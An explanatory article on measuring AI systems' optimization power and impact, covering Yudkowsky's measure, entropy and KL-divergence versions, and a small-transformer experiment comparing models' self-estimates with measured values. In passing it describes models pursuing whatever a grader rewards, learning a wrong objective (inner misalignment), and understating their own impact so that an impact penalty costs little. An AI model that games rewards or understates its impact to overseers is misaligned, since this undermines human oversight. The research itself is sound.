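# How accurately language models report their own optimization power and impact

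## What optimization power and impact mean, and what it is to ask a model about them

Optimization power measures how strongly a system steers events towards a narrow set of outcomes. Impact measures how differently events turn out because of the system. Both compare what happens with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the system had not responded to its situation, or had not acted at all. AI models now take part in many events whose baseline nobody observes, so it would be useful if models could estimate their own optimization power and impact. There is little direct evidence on whether any model can. A 2024 experiment compared very small models' estimates of both quantities with measured values, and most other evidence comes from tests of related abilities, such as a model's predictions of its own behavior.

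Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that take a text and assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 40 percent. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a later stage of training, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly graded outputs more probable. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a vague request, the policy might assign 30 percent to asking a question back and 70 percent to answering at once. Because reinforcement learning favors outputs that lead to a result, while training on prediction alone favors outputs that match existing text, it is natural to measure how strongly a model steers after reinforcement learning.

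### Yudkowsky's measure

The usual starting point is *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a powerful agent is one that achieves outcomes few others would match or beat by its own preferences. Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that share. For example, an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has a share of 2/8, or one quarter, which gives 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the shares become extremely small. A random reordering of a book's letters, for instance, has far less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching a play by Shakespeare.

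Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, therefore puts a default probability distribution in place of the count:

OP(x) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

In this version, 2 bits means that things would have gone this well by default one time in four. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its optimization power is the average of their values in bits, weighted by each outcome's probability under that action.

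The measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another and how much effort the system made, though people often have both in mind when they call a system powerful. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes earns about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. On effort, a commenter on the 2023 review imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but the bits differ enormously. The formula also ignores the number of attempts, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained. A model could therefore report accurately how hard it worked and still be far off about its optimization power.

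### The dispute over baselines

The discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a tidying robot. A room is either tidy or untidy, and its owner puts the chance that it will be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. She switches the robot on and the room ends up tidy. Since 2048 is 2 to the power 11, the robot has exerted 11 bits of optimization.

The 11-bit score depends entirely on the baseline. If the owner had an even chance of tidying the room herself, the same robot making the same movements would score 1 bit. Several participants in the discussion object that a baseline consists of somebody's beliefs about a world that did not happen, so the figure describes the observer as well as the robot. An observer with complete information would have known that the robot was going to tidy the room, so there seems to be no alternative for that observer to compare with.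 One commenter adds that finding the right default distribution is more or less the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a theory of optimization ought to explain that difference instead of taking it as an input.

The reply is that the robot's score compares the actual world with a fixed alternative, the world without the robot. Learning more about the actual world need not shrink the distance between the two, and becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score. A controlled experiment removes the need to imagine the alternative. The experimenter sets up the same messy room many times, sometimes with the robot and sometimes without it, and records what happens. With enough repetitions, the frequency of tidy rooms without the robot can be measured, so the score no longer depends on the observer's beliefs.

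The reply answers the charge of subjectivity but is weaker against the complaint about choice, because the experiment fixes a baseline without showing that it is the right one. One could remove the robot's contribution by taking it away, leaving it in the room with its sensors off, or letting it move at random, and each arrangement might give a different number. For a language model, the choices include no output, a random output, the output of the same model before fine-tuning, and an output the model produced in response to some other history, as in the split-history method. Using no baseline is worse. Another commenter points out that one could then pad the list of outcomes with endless ways for the laws of physics to break, and every agent would appear to have hit a minute target. So the question "how much optimization power do you have?" has no correct answer, from a model or anyone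 else, until the questioner specifies the baseline.

### Narrowing the outcomes and changing them

Yudkowsky's measure also requires a ranking of outcomes, and for a trained model nobody may know the ranking. A different definition needs only probabilities. It rests on entropy, which is a measure of how unpredictable a set of outcomes is:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a certain outcome has zero. Optimization power (Op) in this sense is the entropy of the baseline minus the entropy of the outcomes under the policy. A positive Op means the policy made the future more predictable.

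Impact, or Imp, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution Q would serve as a forecast when outcomes really follow another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence of the coin's distribution from the forecast is 0.511 nats. Imp is the KL divergence of the distribution of outcomes with the policy (P) from the baseline distribution (Q).

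Suppose that 90 percent of the visitors to a town eat at the restaurant on the square and 10 percent at the one by the river. After a recommendation system is introduced, the visitors divide evenly. The entropy of their choices rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, so Op is about −0.37, which means the system has widened the range of outcomes. The system has still changed where visitors eat, and Imp is about 0.51 nats. The table compares this case with three others.

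| Baseline | With the policy | Op (nats) | Imp (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 50:50 | −0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50:50 | 90:10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90:10 | 10:90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Tidy room 1 time in 2048 | Tidy room every time | 0.004 | 7.62 |

When every outcome is equally likely at baseline, Op and Imp are equal. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, a system that sends nine in ten visitors to the river instead of the square has an Op of zero, because the new pattern is as predictable as the old one, yet it has the larger impact of the two recommendation systems.

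Yudkowsky's measure gives the tidying robot 11 bits, or 7.62 nats, which is also its impact in the table, but its Op is close to zero. The room was almost certain to be untidy before the robot acted and is certain to be tidy now, so its entropy has barely changed, and entropy doesn't depend on which state the owner prefers. Two definitions that share the name "optimization power" therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand on the same robot. Op is a sound measure of narrowing but a poor guide to whether a system brought about something rare and wanted. Either Yudkowsky's figure or Imp is better for that.

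### Four questions and two ways of asking

A model's optimization power (Op) is how strongly it steers outcomes, which is easy to confuse with how often it succeeds. Suppose there are eight outcomes, equally likely at baseline, and four of them count as success. A policy that spreads evenly over the four successes always succeeds and has an Op of 1 bit. A policy that always produces the same success also never fails, but its Op is 3 bits. A policy that always produces the same failure has an Op of 3 bits too, though it never succeeds. So a model that predicts its success rate perfectly has not thereby reported its optimization power.

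The direction in which a model steers is a separate matter, and outsiders can test it without asking the model. In one procedure, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on matched sets of invented documents. The two sets imply opposite preferences for the grader (whatever scores the model's outputs). The researchers then give both copies the same task and measure how far each copy's behavior follows the preference its documents implied. If the model pursues whatever it expects the grader to reward, the two copies will behave differently. The test shows what the model steers towards and how readily its behavior shifts when its beliefs about the grader change. It does not show how much the model changes in the world, which is the question Imp covers.

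One of the two ways to get a figure from a model is a self-estimate, a number for optimization or impact that an experimenter computes from the model's own predictions of what follows its actions. The procedure is the same as for the measured value, but it uses the model's forecasts instead of observed outcomes. Suppose a policy shifts outcomes from 50:50 at baseline to 90:10, an Op of 0.37 nats. If the model gets the baseline right but forecasts a shift to only 70:30, its self-estimate is 0.08 nats. If it forecasts 90:10 correctly but also expects 90:10 at baseline, its self-estimate is zero. Errors can come from either forecast, and a model can predict very accurately what will happen under its policy but be unable to predict what would have happened otherwise.

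A self-report is the model's answer, in words or numbers, to a question about itself. The model must be able to handle the question, and the 2024 experiment's tiny transformers, small versions of the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, could not. A model's self-report may disagree with what its predictions imply. For example, a chatbot might call its influence on a user negligible, while its predictions of what the user would choose with and without its advice imply a large effect.

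### Judging the answer

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) score models' statements about their own behavior. They measure how often a model does something under a range of conditions, ask the model to predict those rates, and compare the predictions with the measurements. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each subject in a large multiple-choice exam. The same method applies to optimization with little change.

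Correlation shows whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured values. Signed bias, the average of prediction minus measurement, shows whether they run too high or too low. Suppose a model's true Op on three tasks is 1, 2 and 3 bits. Reports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits correlate perfectly with the truth but understate it by 1.8 bits on average. A report of 2 bits every time has no bias but doesn't show which task involved the most steering. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, gave constant answers like this when it put its rate of giving in to pushback at 0 percent for every subject. Bias is the less serious fault, because someone with a few measured values can correct for it, provided that it stays the same in situations where nobody can measure. Uncorrelated reports can't be corrected this way. Blandfort and Pawar also compute a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor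 would reach given the random error in the measurements, because a low correlation may come from poor measurements rather than poor predictions.

A model may answer a question about itself accurately without drawing on self-knowledge. Privileged access is knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same information lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. People know that they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while others have to infer it from signs. The paper also describes a case where a model only appeared to have privileged access. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model, after writing a sentence, could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues then showed that the model's answers tracked the sentence's style, which any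 reader can judge, and not the actual setting.

Blandfort and Pawar guard against this with a generic-subject control, in which the model answers the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If that answer predicts the model's behavior equally well, the self-report contained nothing specific to the model. Another common test is to train two models on the same records of one model's behavior and check whether that model predicts itself better than the other does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran this test in both directions with two models of about eight billion parameters and found no advantage for self-prediction. Binder and colleagues had earlier found an advantage, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

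Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a positive result would not be enough to show introspection in the strong sense, which also requires the report to come from an internal representation *about* the model's other representations. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal signal passes a threshold could detect tampering reliably, but nobody would say it monitors itself.

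Optimization power depends on what the policy tends to do and on how the world responds with and without that policy. A model might have privileged access to the first but has none to the second. A correct estimate would still be useful to a developer, even if it came entirely from general knowledge of AI systems and their surroundings. But in that case, a separate forecasting model with no stake in the answer could also provide it.

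### Why anyone would ask

Experimenters have little need to ask a model about its impact in a laboratory, because they can run the same task with and without the model. That comparison is rarely possible in deployment. When someone consults a chatbot about a job offer, for example, there is no record of what she would have decided without it. Blandfort and Pawar note that evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long interactions involving tools and several parties are expensive to construct and hard to measure faithfully. Developers may therefore ask the model itself. Yudkowsky expected exact optimization power to be impossible to calculate for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the concept as a standard to approximate.

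A self-estimate would fill the gap, since an experimenter can ask a model to predict the effects of actions it never took. Self-estimates could also be used in proposals to penalize an AI system for its impact during training, because the training algorithm needs a number for impact each time it applies the penalty. If the model's number is too low, the system can have a large impact and lose little reward.

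## Measuring optimization and impact from outside in small transformers

Checking a model's estimate of its own optimization power requires a measured value to compare it with. In the series *Independent AI Research* (begun in 2021), J Bostock describes an experiment from March and April 2024 that produced such values for very small transformers. The models chose numbers in a mathematical sequence, and the sequence's rule determined what came next. Because a computer can apply the rule any number of times, Bostock could compare what followed a model's choices with what would have followed other choices.

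### The sequence and the training

Each number in the sequence depends on the sixteen before it. The rule adds 1 to each of the sixteen, multiplies the sums together, takes the remainder after dividing by 17, and then takes the remainder after dividing that by 8. A random value replaces the result in 2 percent of cases, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 98 percent of the time. The rule adds 8 in odd positions, so numbers run from 0 to 7 in even positions and from 8 to 15 in odd ones.

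Bostock first trained transformers to predict the next number from the previous twenty, with five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Even a small language model today has billions of parameters.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model chose the number for an odd position and the rule generated the number after it. If that next number belonged to a rewarded set, Bostock trained the model to make the same choice more probable. The rewarded set was {0, 4}, {0, 2, 4, 6} or {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6}, out of eight possible values. Fine-tuning each of the twenty models on each of the three sets produced sixty fine-tuned models.

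To succeed reliably, a model had to account for how its choice would combine with the numbers already there. Suppose the product of the fifteen earlier factors leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Choosing 8 then makes the next value 1, choosing 9 makes it 2, and so on up to 15, which makes it 0. If the remainder is 2, choosing 9 makes the next value 3, and every choice from 8 to 15 leads to an odd number. So after some histories, a model that keeps to the usual range can reach an even number only by luck.

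Fine-tuning on the reward alone quickly damaged the models' ability to predict the sequence. Bostock therefore added "maintenance" training, which was further training on prediction with much smaller adjustments. This kept the predictions usable for computing self-estimates later. Bostock also tried to train the models away from unsuccessful choices, but even tiny adjustments made them worse at every task, so Bostock trained them only on successful choices.

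Under all three rewards, the models did much better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But size is an imperfect guide to ability here, because errors in the original prediction training rose again at the few largest sizes. The large models also showed signs of overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't hold elsewhere.

### The split-history method

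The split-history method measures optimization power (Op) without requiring the experimenter to decide what counts as the model "doing nothing". It keeps the model's own choices but disconnects them from the situation, as if a thermostat were reading the temperature of a different house. The heating would come on as often as before, but its timing would no longer depend on the temperature of the rooms it heats.

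The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take a set of sequences that each end just before an odd position.
2. Give each sequence to the model and append the number it chooses.
3. Apply the rule to find the next value in every sequence, and calculate the entropy of these values. This is the actual entropy.
4. Take the number that the model chose for one of the sequences, and append it to all the original sequences instead.
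5. Apply the rule again and calculate the entropy of the next values. This is one sample of the baseline entropy.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the number chosen for each of the other sequences, and average the results.
7. Subtract the actual entropy from the average baseline entropy. The difference is Op.

Bostock used 200 sequences, which gave 200 actual outcomes and 40,000 baseline outcomes, and averaged ten runs. The models always picked their most probable option during these measurements, whereas they had chosen with some randomness in the reinforcement learning stage.

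In a simpler example, a lamp starts on or off with equal probability, and a controller can flip the switch or leave it alone. The controller flips the switch whenever the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off and the actual entropy is zero. The baseline applies the same action whether the lamp starts on or off. Always flipping the switch and never flipping it both leave the lamp on or off with equal probability, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. The controller's Op is therefore 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

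Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, analyze a controller with these same two actions. They prove that, for each bit of information a controller has about a system's state, it can remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best action that ignores the state. The lamp controller has one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. The theorem shows that a model cannot narrow outcomes much further than the best fixed choice would unless its choices depend on the history. It doesn't cap Op exactly, because the split-history baseline is an average over the model's own choices, and the best fixed choice might do better than that average.

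Step 6 averages the entropies because pooling all 40,000 baseline outcomes and calculating their entropy once would give too high a result. *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions*, an earlier post that set out the split-history idea, explains why with an agent that cancels 80 percent of any disturbance. The agent reduces the spread of outcomes to a fifth, so its Op should be ln 5, or 1.61 nats. When the agent responds to the wrong disturbance, its corrections add variation of their own. Pooling would count that variation as part of the baseline, giving 1.86 nats for disturbances that follow a bell curve. Holding each correction fixed and then averaging the entropies gives the correct 1.61.

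According to the same post, the method cannot handle an agent with several separate sets of inputs and outputs, because the history no longer splits cleanly. This seriously limits its use for measuring a language model at work, because a model that edits a file, reads the error message and edits the file again is responding to a history it has already changed.

Split histories also miss any effect of a fixed habit. If a model chose 13 for every sequence, the actual and baseline outcomes would be identical and Op would be zero, even if training had given the model this habit and the habit had changed what came next. By this method, a chatbot that recommends the same restaurant to everyone has no optimization power and no impact, even if its recommendations fill the restaurant. Bostock points out that some other baselines, such as a random choice, would register these habits.

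As a check, Bostock replaced the model with the sequence's own rule and measured how much the rule optimized the next value. The result was above zero because the sequence is more orderly than a series of random steps. Every fine-tuned model scored at least this high, and larger models had higher Op.

### The optimization that a success rate implies

Bostock next worked out how much optimization a model's score should involve. Let n be the number of possible outcomes, p the share of them that are rewarded, and s the model's success rate. Suppose the model has no preference among the rewarded values, and none among the others. Each of the np rewarded values then has a probability of s/(np), and each unrewarded value has a probability of (1−s)/(n(1−p)). The entropy of the outcomes is:

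H(actual) = −s ln(s/(np)) − (1−s) ln((1−s)/(n(1−p)))

Suppose also that the baseline is flat, which means that all n values are equally likely when the model's choice comes from another history. The baseline entropy is then ln n, and n cancels in the subtraction:

Op = H(baseline) − H(actual) ≈ s ln(s/p) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−p))

The same score can imply very different amounts of optimization, depending on how many values count as success.

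| Rewarded values | Op implied by 85% success (nats) | Op implied by 100% success (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

With six rewarded values, a model choosing at random would succeed 75 percent of the time, so an 85 percent success rate requires hardly any steering.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) derives the same quantity from prediction. In its example, cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the mouse's moves by assuming that it pursues the cheese, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. The average log probability of the moves is −0.50 under the best such prediction and −0.69 under random guessing, a difference of 0.19. Bostock's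 formula also gives 0.19 for a success rate of 0.8 and a rewarded share of 0.5.

The agreement makes the formula easier to interpret as the amount of narrowing that pursuit of the goal would explain. Like Op, both measures can be high for a policy that reliably *misses* the goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this attach a minus sign when a policy does worse than random.

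Bostock compared the formula with the split-history measurements and found that success rates predicted measured Op with high accuracy. Under the formula's assumptions, no model should fall below the predicted value, because spreading outcomes evenly within the successes and within the failures gives the highest entropy that a success rate allows. Some models did fall below it, and Bostock attributes this to measurement error and to the assumption of a flat baseline, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

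An uneven baseline can matter a lot when the implied Op is small. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of 2.08 nats. If the true baseline entropy were 1.98 nats, a model whose score implied an Op of 0.03 nats would have a measured Op of about −0.07 nats, and it would appear to widen the range of outcomes slightly. The formula is therefore least reliable for models with six rewarded values.

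### Optimizing more than the score requires

A model can also have far more optimization power than its score implies. Suppose six of the eight values count as success, including 2 but not 3, and a model produces 2 in 85 percent of cases and 3 in the other 15 percent. Its success rate is 85 percent, so the formula implies an Op of 0.03 nats. But the entropy of an 85:15 split is only 0.42 nats, so its actual Op is 2.08 − 0.42, or 1.66 nats. Bostock's example is hypothetical, since the rule of the sequence doesn't allow such complete control.

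The gap between actual and implied Op, called excess optimization, can arise in several ways. The table shows four models that all succeed 75 percent of the time when the rewarded set is {0, 2, 4, 6}, which implies an Op of 0.13 nats for each.

| Values the model produces | Actual Op (nats) |
|---|---|
| All four rewarded values equally often, and all four others equally often | 0.13 |
| Only 0 and 2 among the rewarded values, and all four others equally often | 0.65 |
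| All four rewarded values equally often, and only 7 among the others | 0.48 |
| 0, 2, 4 and 7, each a quarter of the time | 0.69 |

The model that produces 0, 2, 4 and 7 equally often succeeds only 75 percent of the time on the reward it was meant to learn, but it would be perfect for a reward that counted 7 as a success and 6 as a failure. When training on one objective produces a system that pursues another, researchers call it inner misalignment, and Bostock regards every pattern in the table with excess optimization as a form of it. A model that had learned the right objective imperfectly could also succeed 75 percent of the time. Excess optimization helps to distinguish the two cases, because the outcomes of an imperfect learner need not be concentrated on a few values.

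Excess optimization suggests that a model has learned a wrong objective, but doesn't prove it. The sequence might make some rewarded values easier to reach than others, and a model that took the easy ones would show excess optimization without having learned a wrong objective. The excess can also be harmless. If someone asks a chatbot for any even number and it always answers 2, it narrows the outcomes more than the request requires, but probably nobody would mind. Bostock also cautions that a measure based on outcomes may not match the target that a study of the model's internal workings would identify.

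Most of the trained models were close to the value their scores implied, and Bostock concludes that reinforcement learning had mostly taught them the intended objective. However, the models usually exceeded that value somewhat, and Bostock says in a later comment that learned policies typically optimize the world more than a given reward strictly requires.

### Telling which reward a model learned

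Bostock scored the models on each other's tasks to see what excess optimization looks like when a model really has learned a different objective. This works because a model's measured Op depends only on the outcomes it produces. Changing which values count as success changes the model's score and the Op which that score implies, but not the measured Op.

Suppose a model trained on {0, 4} succeeds 85 percent of the time and spreads its failures evenly over the other six values. Its score implies an Op of 0.80 nats, which an experimenter would also measure if the baseline were flat. If we score the same model as if the reward had been {0, 2, 4, 6}, its outputs of 2 and 6 count as successes and its score rises to 90 percent. But on this easier task, that score implies an Op of only 0.37 nats, less than half the measured value. A model trained on {0, 2, 4, 6} that succeeds 85 percent of the time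 would have an implied and a measured Op of 0.27 nats.

Anyone who looked only at scores would prefer the model that scored 90 percent, which had learned the wrong reward. In the experiment, models trained on two rewarded values similarly did well on the task with four, usually, and sometimes did better than models of similar size trained for that task. When Bostock plotted measured against implied Op, the models trained on the reward in question separated from those trained on a different one, even though {0, 4} is a subset of {0, 2, 4, 6}, so every success at the narrower task is also a success at the broader one.

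The test depends on having the right candidate rewards. Bostock knew all three rewards in advance and only had to match models to them, but a developer who suspects that a deployed model has learned a wrong objective may have no list to try. MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to this situation by searching a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts a system's behavior. Their example is a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unspecified direction. The search covers only goals in the chosen class, so the experimenter still has to make that class wide enough.

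### Measuring impact

Op measures only the narrowing of outcomes, but Bostock's larger aim was to measure how much a policy changes the world. The formula for implied Op suggested a way to do this, because it has the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions over success and failure, one with a success rate of s and the other with a success rate of p. Bostock's measure of impact (Imp) extends the comparison to the full range of outcomes. It is the KL divergence of the outcomes when the model responds to its own history from the outcomes when its choice comes from another history. The split-history method provides both distributions. With a flat baseline, each of the n values has a baseline probability of 1/n and the divergence is ln n − H(actual), so Imp equals Op.

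A model's success rate also sets a lower limit on its impact. Let s′ be the success rate in the baseline:

Imp ≥ s ln(s/s′) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−s′))

An example shows where the limit comes from. In the baseline, 0 appears 40 percent of the time and 4 appears 10 percent of the time. Both are rewarded, and all other outcomes are failures. A policy that raises the success rate from 50 to 80 percent changes the distribution least if it multiplies the probability of every success by 1.6, so that 0 appears 64 percent of the time and 4 appears 16 percent of the time, and reduces the probability of every failure by the same proportion. The impact is then 0.19 nats, which is the lower limit. If the policy instead produced 0 and 4 equally often, at 40 percent each, the success rate would be the same but the impact would be at least 0.37 nats. Any change to the baseline's relative probabilities among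 the successes or among the failures increases the divergence.

Unlike the formula for implied Op, this bound doesn't require a flat baseline, but it worked less well in practice. Larger models had more impact, as expected, but the ratio of their impact to the lower bound was smaller than for small models. The models also seemed to lie along three separate lines, so a single fitted line was misleading.

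Bostock suspects that the lower bounds were too low, rather than the measured impacts too high. The models' baseline success rates were quite high, which reduces the bound. For a model that succeeds 85 percent of the time, the bound is 0.27 nats if the baseline success rate is 50 percent but only 0.10 if it is 65 percent. A model can do well in the baseline if it favors numbers that tend to lead to rewarded values whatever the history. For example, 13 leads to 2 more often than 15 does. Baseline success hardly varied with model size, so Bostock suggests that models of all sizes had acquired roughly the same bias, or that the sequence itself was uneven. If the models acquired the bias in training, the method counts part of what they learned as baseline success.

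Bostock repeated the cross-evaluation with Imp. Models trained on a different reward again moved away from the lower bound more steeply than models trained on the reward in question, but the difference between the two groups was less clear than with Op. The models trained on six rewarded values did so badly that Bostock could not calculate their lower bounds, so the comparison leaves them out.

Bostock also derived versions of Op and Imp for continuous quantities, intending to apply them to the activations inside a neural network. C is how far the outcome moves after a change when the agent can respond, divided by how far it moves when the agent's action stays fixed. Op is −ln C, and Imp is −ln C + C(C−1). An agent that cancels 80 percent of a disturbance has a C of 0.2, an Op of 1.61 and an Imp of 1.45. An agent that doubles every disturbance has a C of 2, an Op of −0.69 and an Imp of 1.31,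 so it has a large impact even though it makes the outcome less predictable. Bostock calls the continuous measure of impact speculative and has not tested it.

The lower bound on impact also requires a task with only two outcomes, success and failure. Many tasks have degrees of success, such as writing a program that runs as fast as possible, and Bostock has no simple formula that links the score on these tasks to a minimum impact. Finding a minimum would require new mathematics or a way to divide the task into a series of pass-or-fail tests.

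On any task, both measures miss effects that the experimenter does not record. Bostock recorded the exact value of the next number, so a model's preference for 2 over other rewarded values could show up as excess. If Bostock had recorded only whether each number counted as a success, every model's impact would have equaled its lower bound, and the model that produced only 2 and 3 would have looked the same as one that spread its outcomes evenly within the successes and within the failures.

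## What the same small models estimated about themselves

Bostock's small transformers could both predict and choose the next number in the sequence, so their predictions could replace the sequence's rule in the split-history method. This gave each model a self-estimate of its optimization power (Op) and its impact (Imp), which Bostock compared with the measured values. Some models' self-estimates of Op were about right and others were too low. The self-estimates of Imp were less accurate.

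### Estimating without being asked a question

Bostock took the models' estimates from their predictions, without asking them questions in words. In place of the next value produced by the rule, Bostock used the probability the model assigned to each possible value, both after its own choices and after choices taken from other histories, and then calculated Op and Imp from these distributions as before.

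Suppose a model chooses 13 after one history, and the rule would then produce 4. After a second history, the model would choose 9, but the baseline uses 13 instead, and the rule would then produce 7. To estimate its Op correctly, the model must predict 4 in the first case and 7 in the second, even though it would not have chosen 13 there.

The procedure tests whether a model can predict the consequences of its choices. Bostock used the choices the model actually made, so the procedure doesn't test whether the model can predict them. It also doesn't test for privileged access, since any other network that had learned the sequence could make the same forecasts from the same numbers.

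### The results

When six of the eight values were rewarded in training, the models' self-estimates of Op were usually close to the measured values. With four rewarded values, measured Op tended to exceed the self-estimate, and with two the gap was wider. Self-estimates of Imp matched the measurements less well. Bostock published these comparisons as plots, without correlations or average errors, and described the self-evaluation's success as limited.

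The good match with six rewarded values is weaker evidence than it looks, because those models had little optimization to misjudge. If every self-estimate were a third too low, the error for a model with an 85 percent success rate would be only 0.01 nats with six rewarded values, but 0.09 with four and 0.27 with two. On a plot, the models with six rewarded values would lie almost exactly on the line of equality and the others off it, as Bostock found. So the models may all have understated their Op by a similar proportion, which would be easy to correct, or by a proportion that grew as the rewarded set shrank, which would be harder to correct without knowing a model's reward.

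### Learning from one's own successes

Bostock suspects that the maintenance training biased the predictions it was meant to preserve. A model that optimizes strongly produces mostly rewarded values, so it is mostly trained to predict rewarded values. It may then predict them after any choice, including one taken from another history. That would make the predicted baseline too similar to the predicted outcomes, and the self-estimate of Op too low.

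Suppose a model is rewarded for two of eight values and has a true success rate of 90 percent. At baseline all eight values are equally likely, so the baseline success rate is 25 percent. The entropy of the outcomes is 2.08 nats at baseline and 1.13 nats under the model's policy, so the true Op is 0.95 nats. Now suppose the model predicts its own success rate correctly but expects 60 percent success at baseline. If it spreads its predictions evenly within the successes and within the failures, its predicted baseline has an entropy of 1.81 nats. Subtracting the same 1.13 nats gives a self-estimate of about 0.68 nats.

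The table compares this error with two others that the same model might make.

| Forecasts | Success with the policy | Success at baseline | Op (nats) | Imp (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 25% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Too many successes at baseline | 90% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Too many successes in both cases | 95% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Too few successes with the policy | 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

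A general bias towards rewarded values would probably affect both forecasts. The errors would cancel only partly, because a forecast of 90 percent has much less room to rise than one of 25 percent.

The example also suggests why self-estimates might be less accurate for Imp than for Op, though Bostock did not know whether bias explained that result and did not investigate further. In the example, expecting 60 percent success at baseline reduces the self-estimate of Op by less than a third and that of Imp by about three quarters. Op depends only on how spread out the predicted baseline is, and a baseline with 60 percent success is still quite spread out. Imp depends on how surprising the actual outcomes would be to someone who expected the baseline, and frequent successes are not very surprising to someone who already expects success more often than not. If this explains the result, the self-estimates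 of Imp should be too low, and by a larger proportion than those of Op.

The last row of the table has a different cause. A model that has partly forgotten the sequence might give some probability to failures that its choices would avoid. This hardly matters at baseline, where outcomes are already spread out, but it makes the model's own results look less orderly than they are. Forgetting could therefore produce low self-estimates without any bias towards rewarded values. The two entropies would distinguish these explanations, because bias makes the predicted baseline entropy too low, while forgetting makes the predicted entropy under the policy too high.

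### Similar errors in robot models

Much larger models make an error like the one Bostock suspects. A robot world model takes an image of a scene and a series of movements, and predicts what will happen. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the robot's grip or making it release an object too early. They tested 12 model configurations and found a widespread tendency to predict success anyway. Their explanation, which is close to Bostock's, is that successful demonstrations dominate the training data, so the models learn what usually follows from a scene and give too little weight to the movements.

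Yang and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not show that the data caused the fault. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the data in *World Models Dream of Success*. One of their models, Cosmos Policy, resembles Bostock's transformers in that a single network chooses actions and predicts their results, including a score for how well the task will go. The released model barely distinguished success from failure. Its average score was 0.601 on 484 movement sequences that failed in simulation and 0.603 on the successful sequences from which these were made.

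The official training data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, and showing the model these failures more often made almost no difference, so a shortage of failures was not the whole problem. Xu and colleagues then compared training on 140 new failures by the robot's own policy with training on 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. They matched the number of failures per task and the amount of training. Training on the policy's own failures lowered the scores of both successful and failing sequences, leaving a gap of 0.014 between them. Training on the altered demonstrations mainly lowered the scores of failing sequences, leaving a gap of 0.124. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the comparison doesn't show why the altered demonstrations worked better.

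A short proof by Xu and colleagues suggests a reason. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor can ignore the action and still fit the data perfectly, because the situation already determines which action occurred. This no longer works if the data show two actions in the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must then give both the same forecast. The best such forecast is 50 percent, which leaves a prediction error of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats, per pair, while a predictor that uses the action can bring the error close to zero.

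The proof nearly applies to Bostock's original training sequences. In 98 percent of cases, the rule determined the number in an odd position from the history, so a model could ignore that number and predict the next value almost as well. Nothing shows that the models learned this shortcut, but if they did, they would have predicted the results of unusual choices poorly even before reinforcement learning.

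Training on successes doesn't always have this effect. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), Prophet, a robot world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one dataset, still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. These examples show that the model could predict failure, but they don't show how often it wrongly predicted success.

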